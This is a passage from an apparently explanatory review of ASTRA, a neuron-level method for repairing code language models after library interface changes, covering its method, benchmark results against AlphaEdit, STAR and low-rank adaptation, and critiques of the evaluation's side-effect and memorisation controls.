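A real case has between 85 and 293 failing tokens on average, counted over four wordings of the prompt. Each correction also shifts the leads of other tokens that activate the same neurons. ASTRA therefore writes one equation per failing token and solves them together:

*A*λ = deficits,

where each entry of *A* is the effect of one token's correction on another token's lead. The solution is exact only if later layers don't react to the change. Since they do, ASTRA runs the patched model again and solves for the remaining deficits, up to ten times.

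ASTRA also makes smaller changes to neurons that are active on unrelated prompts. This is a simplified version of an idea from AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. In the earlier example, the edit left the input (1, −2) unchanged because its effects on that input cancelled out. AlphaEdit only makes edits whose effects cancel out in this way for a large sample of existing knowledge.

The patches for different neurons are nearly orthogonal on average, with a mean cosine of at most 0.009. Gu, Zhang and colleagues infer that no single shared direction would work for all of them. That is plausible with so many failing tokens, but activations can be negative in these models, so the patches could all point in the same or exactly opposite directions and their positive and negative cosines could still average close to zero. The repair results are better evidence, because the share of solved tasks fell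 by 34.2 percentage points when ASTRA corrected the failing tokens one after another instead of together.

### How many programs then ran correctly

The evaluation had 622 Python tasks (PyEvo) and 708 Rust tasks (RustEvo). For each task, each method received a description of the new interface and a correct solution, and repaired a fresh copy of the model. The repaired copy then had to write the program without the description. The table gives the percentage of programs that passed all their tests. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights.

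| Model and benchmark | No repair | Low-rank adaptation | AlphaEdit | STAR | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B, PyEvo | 7.4 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 40.2 |
| MiniCPM5-1B, RustEvo | 6.2 | 11.6 | 26.4 | 45.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenCoder-8B, PyEvo | 17.4 | 23.5 | 31.2 | 39.7 | 61.9 |
| OpenCoder-8B, RustEvo | 37.1 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 64.0 | 90.8 |
| OxCoder-9B, PyEvo | 20.3 | 45.2 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 47.3 |
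| OxCoder-9B, RustEvo | 32.5 | 74.3 | 62.9 | 72.5 | 82.8 |
| Average | 20.1 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 48.4 | 66.7 |

ASTRA took 2.7 seconds per repair, about half as long as STAR or AlphaEdit.

These figures overstate what a user would gain. Each method learns from a solution to the test task itself, worded differently. A repaired model may therefore pass because it has memorised that solution rather than learned the new interface. Gu, Zhang and colleagues tried another wording, and ASTRA kept its lead, but a different task that uses the same function would have been a better test. All the methods had this advantage, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

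To measure side effects, the researchers repaired a model on one programming problem and compared its predictions on 32 others with the reference solutions. With ASTRA, similarity to the reference fell by 0.1% and 2.0% on the two larger models and by 4.1% on the small one. With AlphaEdit, it fell by 1.4%, 4.8% and 10.8%. The models predicted each token from the correct text before it, and the researchers did not run the resulting programs, so a single wrong token that breaks a program would barely lower the similarity score. Each copy of a model received only one repair, whereas a new library release can change many functions at once. Gu, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which many edits to the same model damaged its general abilities.

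### Where a small change has the most effect

Localisation can still be useful for finding where a small change would have the most effect, even if it doesn't find the cause of the failure. Gu, Zhang and colleagues take roughly this view, since they judge a ranking by the repair it makes possible.

The best evidence for ASTRA's ranking comes from a comparison that changed only how neurons were ranked and kept the patch formula and the number of neurons the same. On OpenCoder, 75.9% of the programs passed with ASTRA's score, compared with 53.6% and 54.5% with two scores based on gradients. The neurons chosen by gradient also needed patches 1.3 to 3.2 times as large, depending on the model and benchmark. On OxCoder, however, the three rankings did about equally well. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen neurons, so it can't show how much any ranking helps.

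The patches add a new direction to the blamed neurons' write vectors and leave the existing content almost untouched. If what these neurons write had caused the failure, a patch that reversed the fault would probably weaken those vectors. In the damaged copy of the 27B model, however, the best repair was to shrink the noise that had caused the failure.

The best place for a small change also depends on the kind of change. ASTRA scores neurons by their direct effect on the output, so it favours late layers and never chose a neuron in the first 58% of the model. AlphaEdit changes layers 4 to 8, which are all in that first 58%, and still nearly doubled the number of programs that passed. A gradient also includes a neuron's indirect effect through later layers, which ASTRA's equations leave out. A ranking by gradient can therefore be right about a neuron's overall influence and still select neurons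 that suit ASTRA's patch badly.

Even a small patch can have side effects. ASTRA's patches were no larger relative to the original write vectors on the 1B model than on the other two models, yet they had more side effects there, perhaps because they changed a larger share of the neurons.
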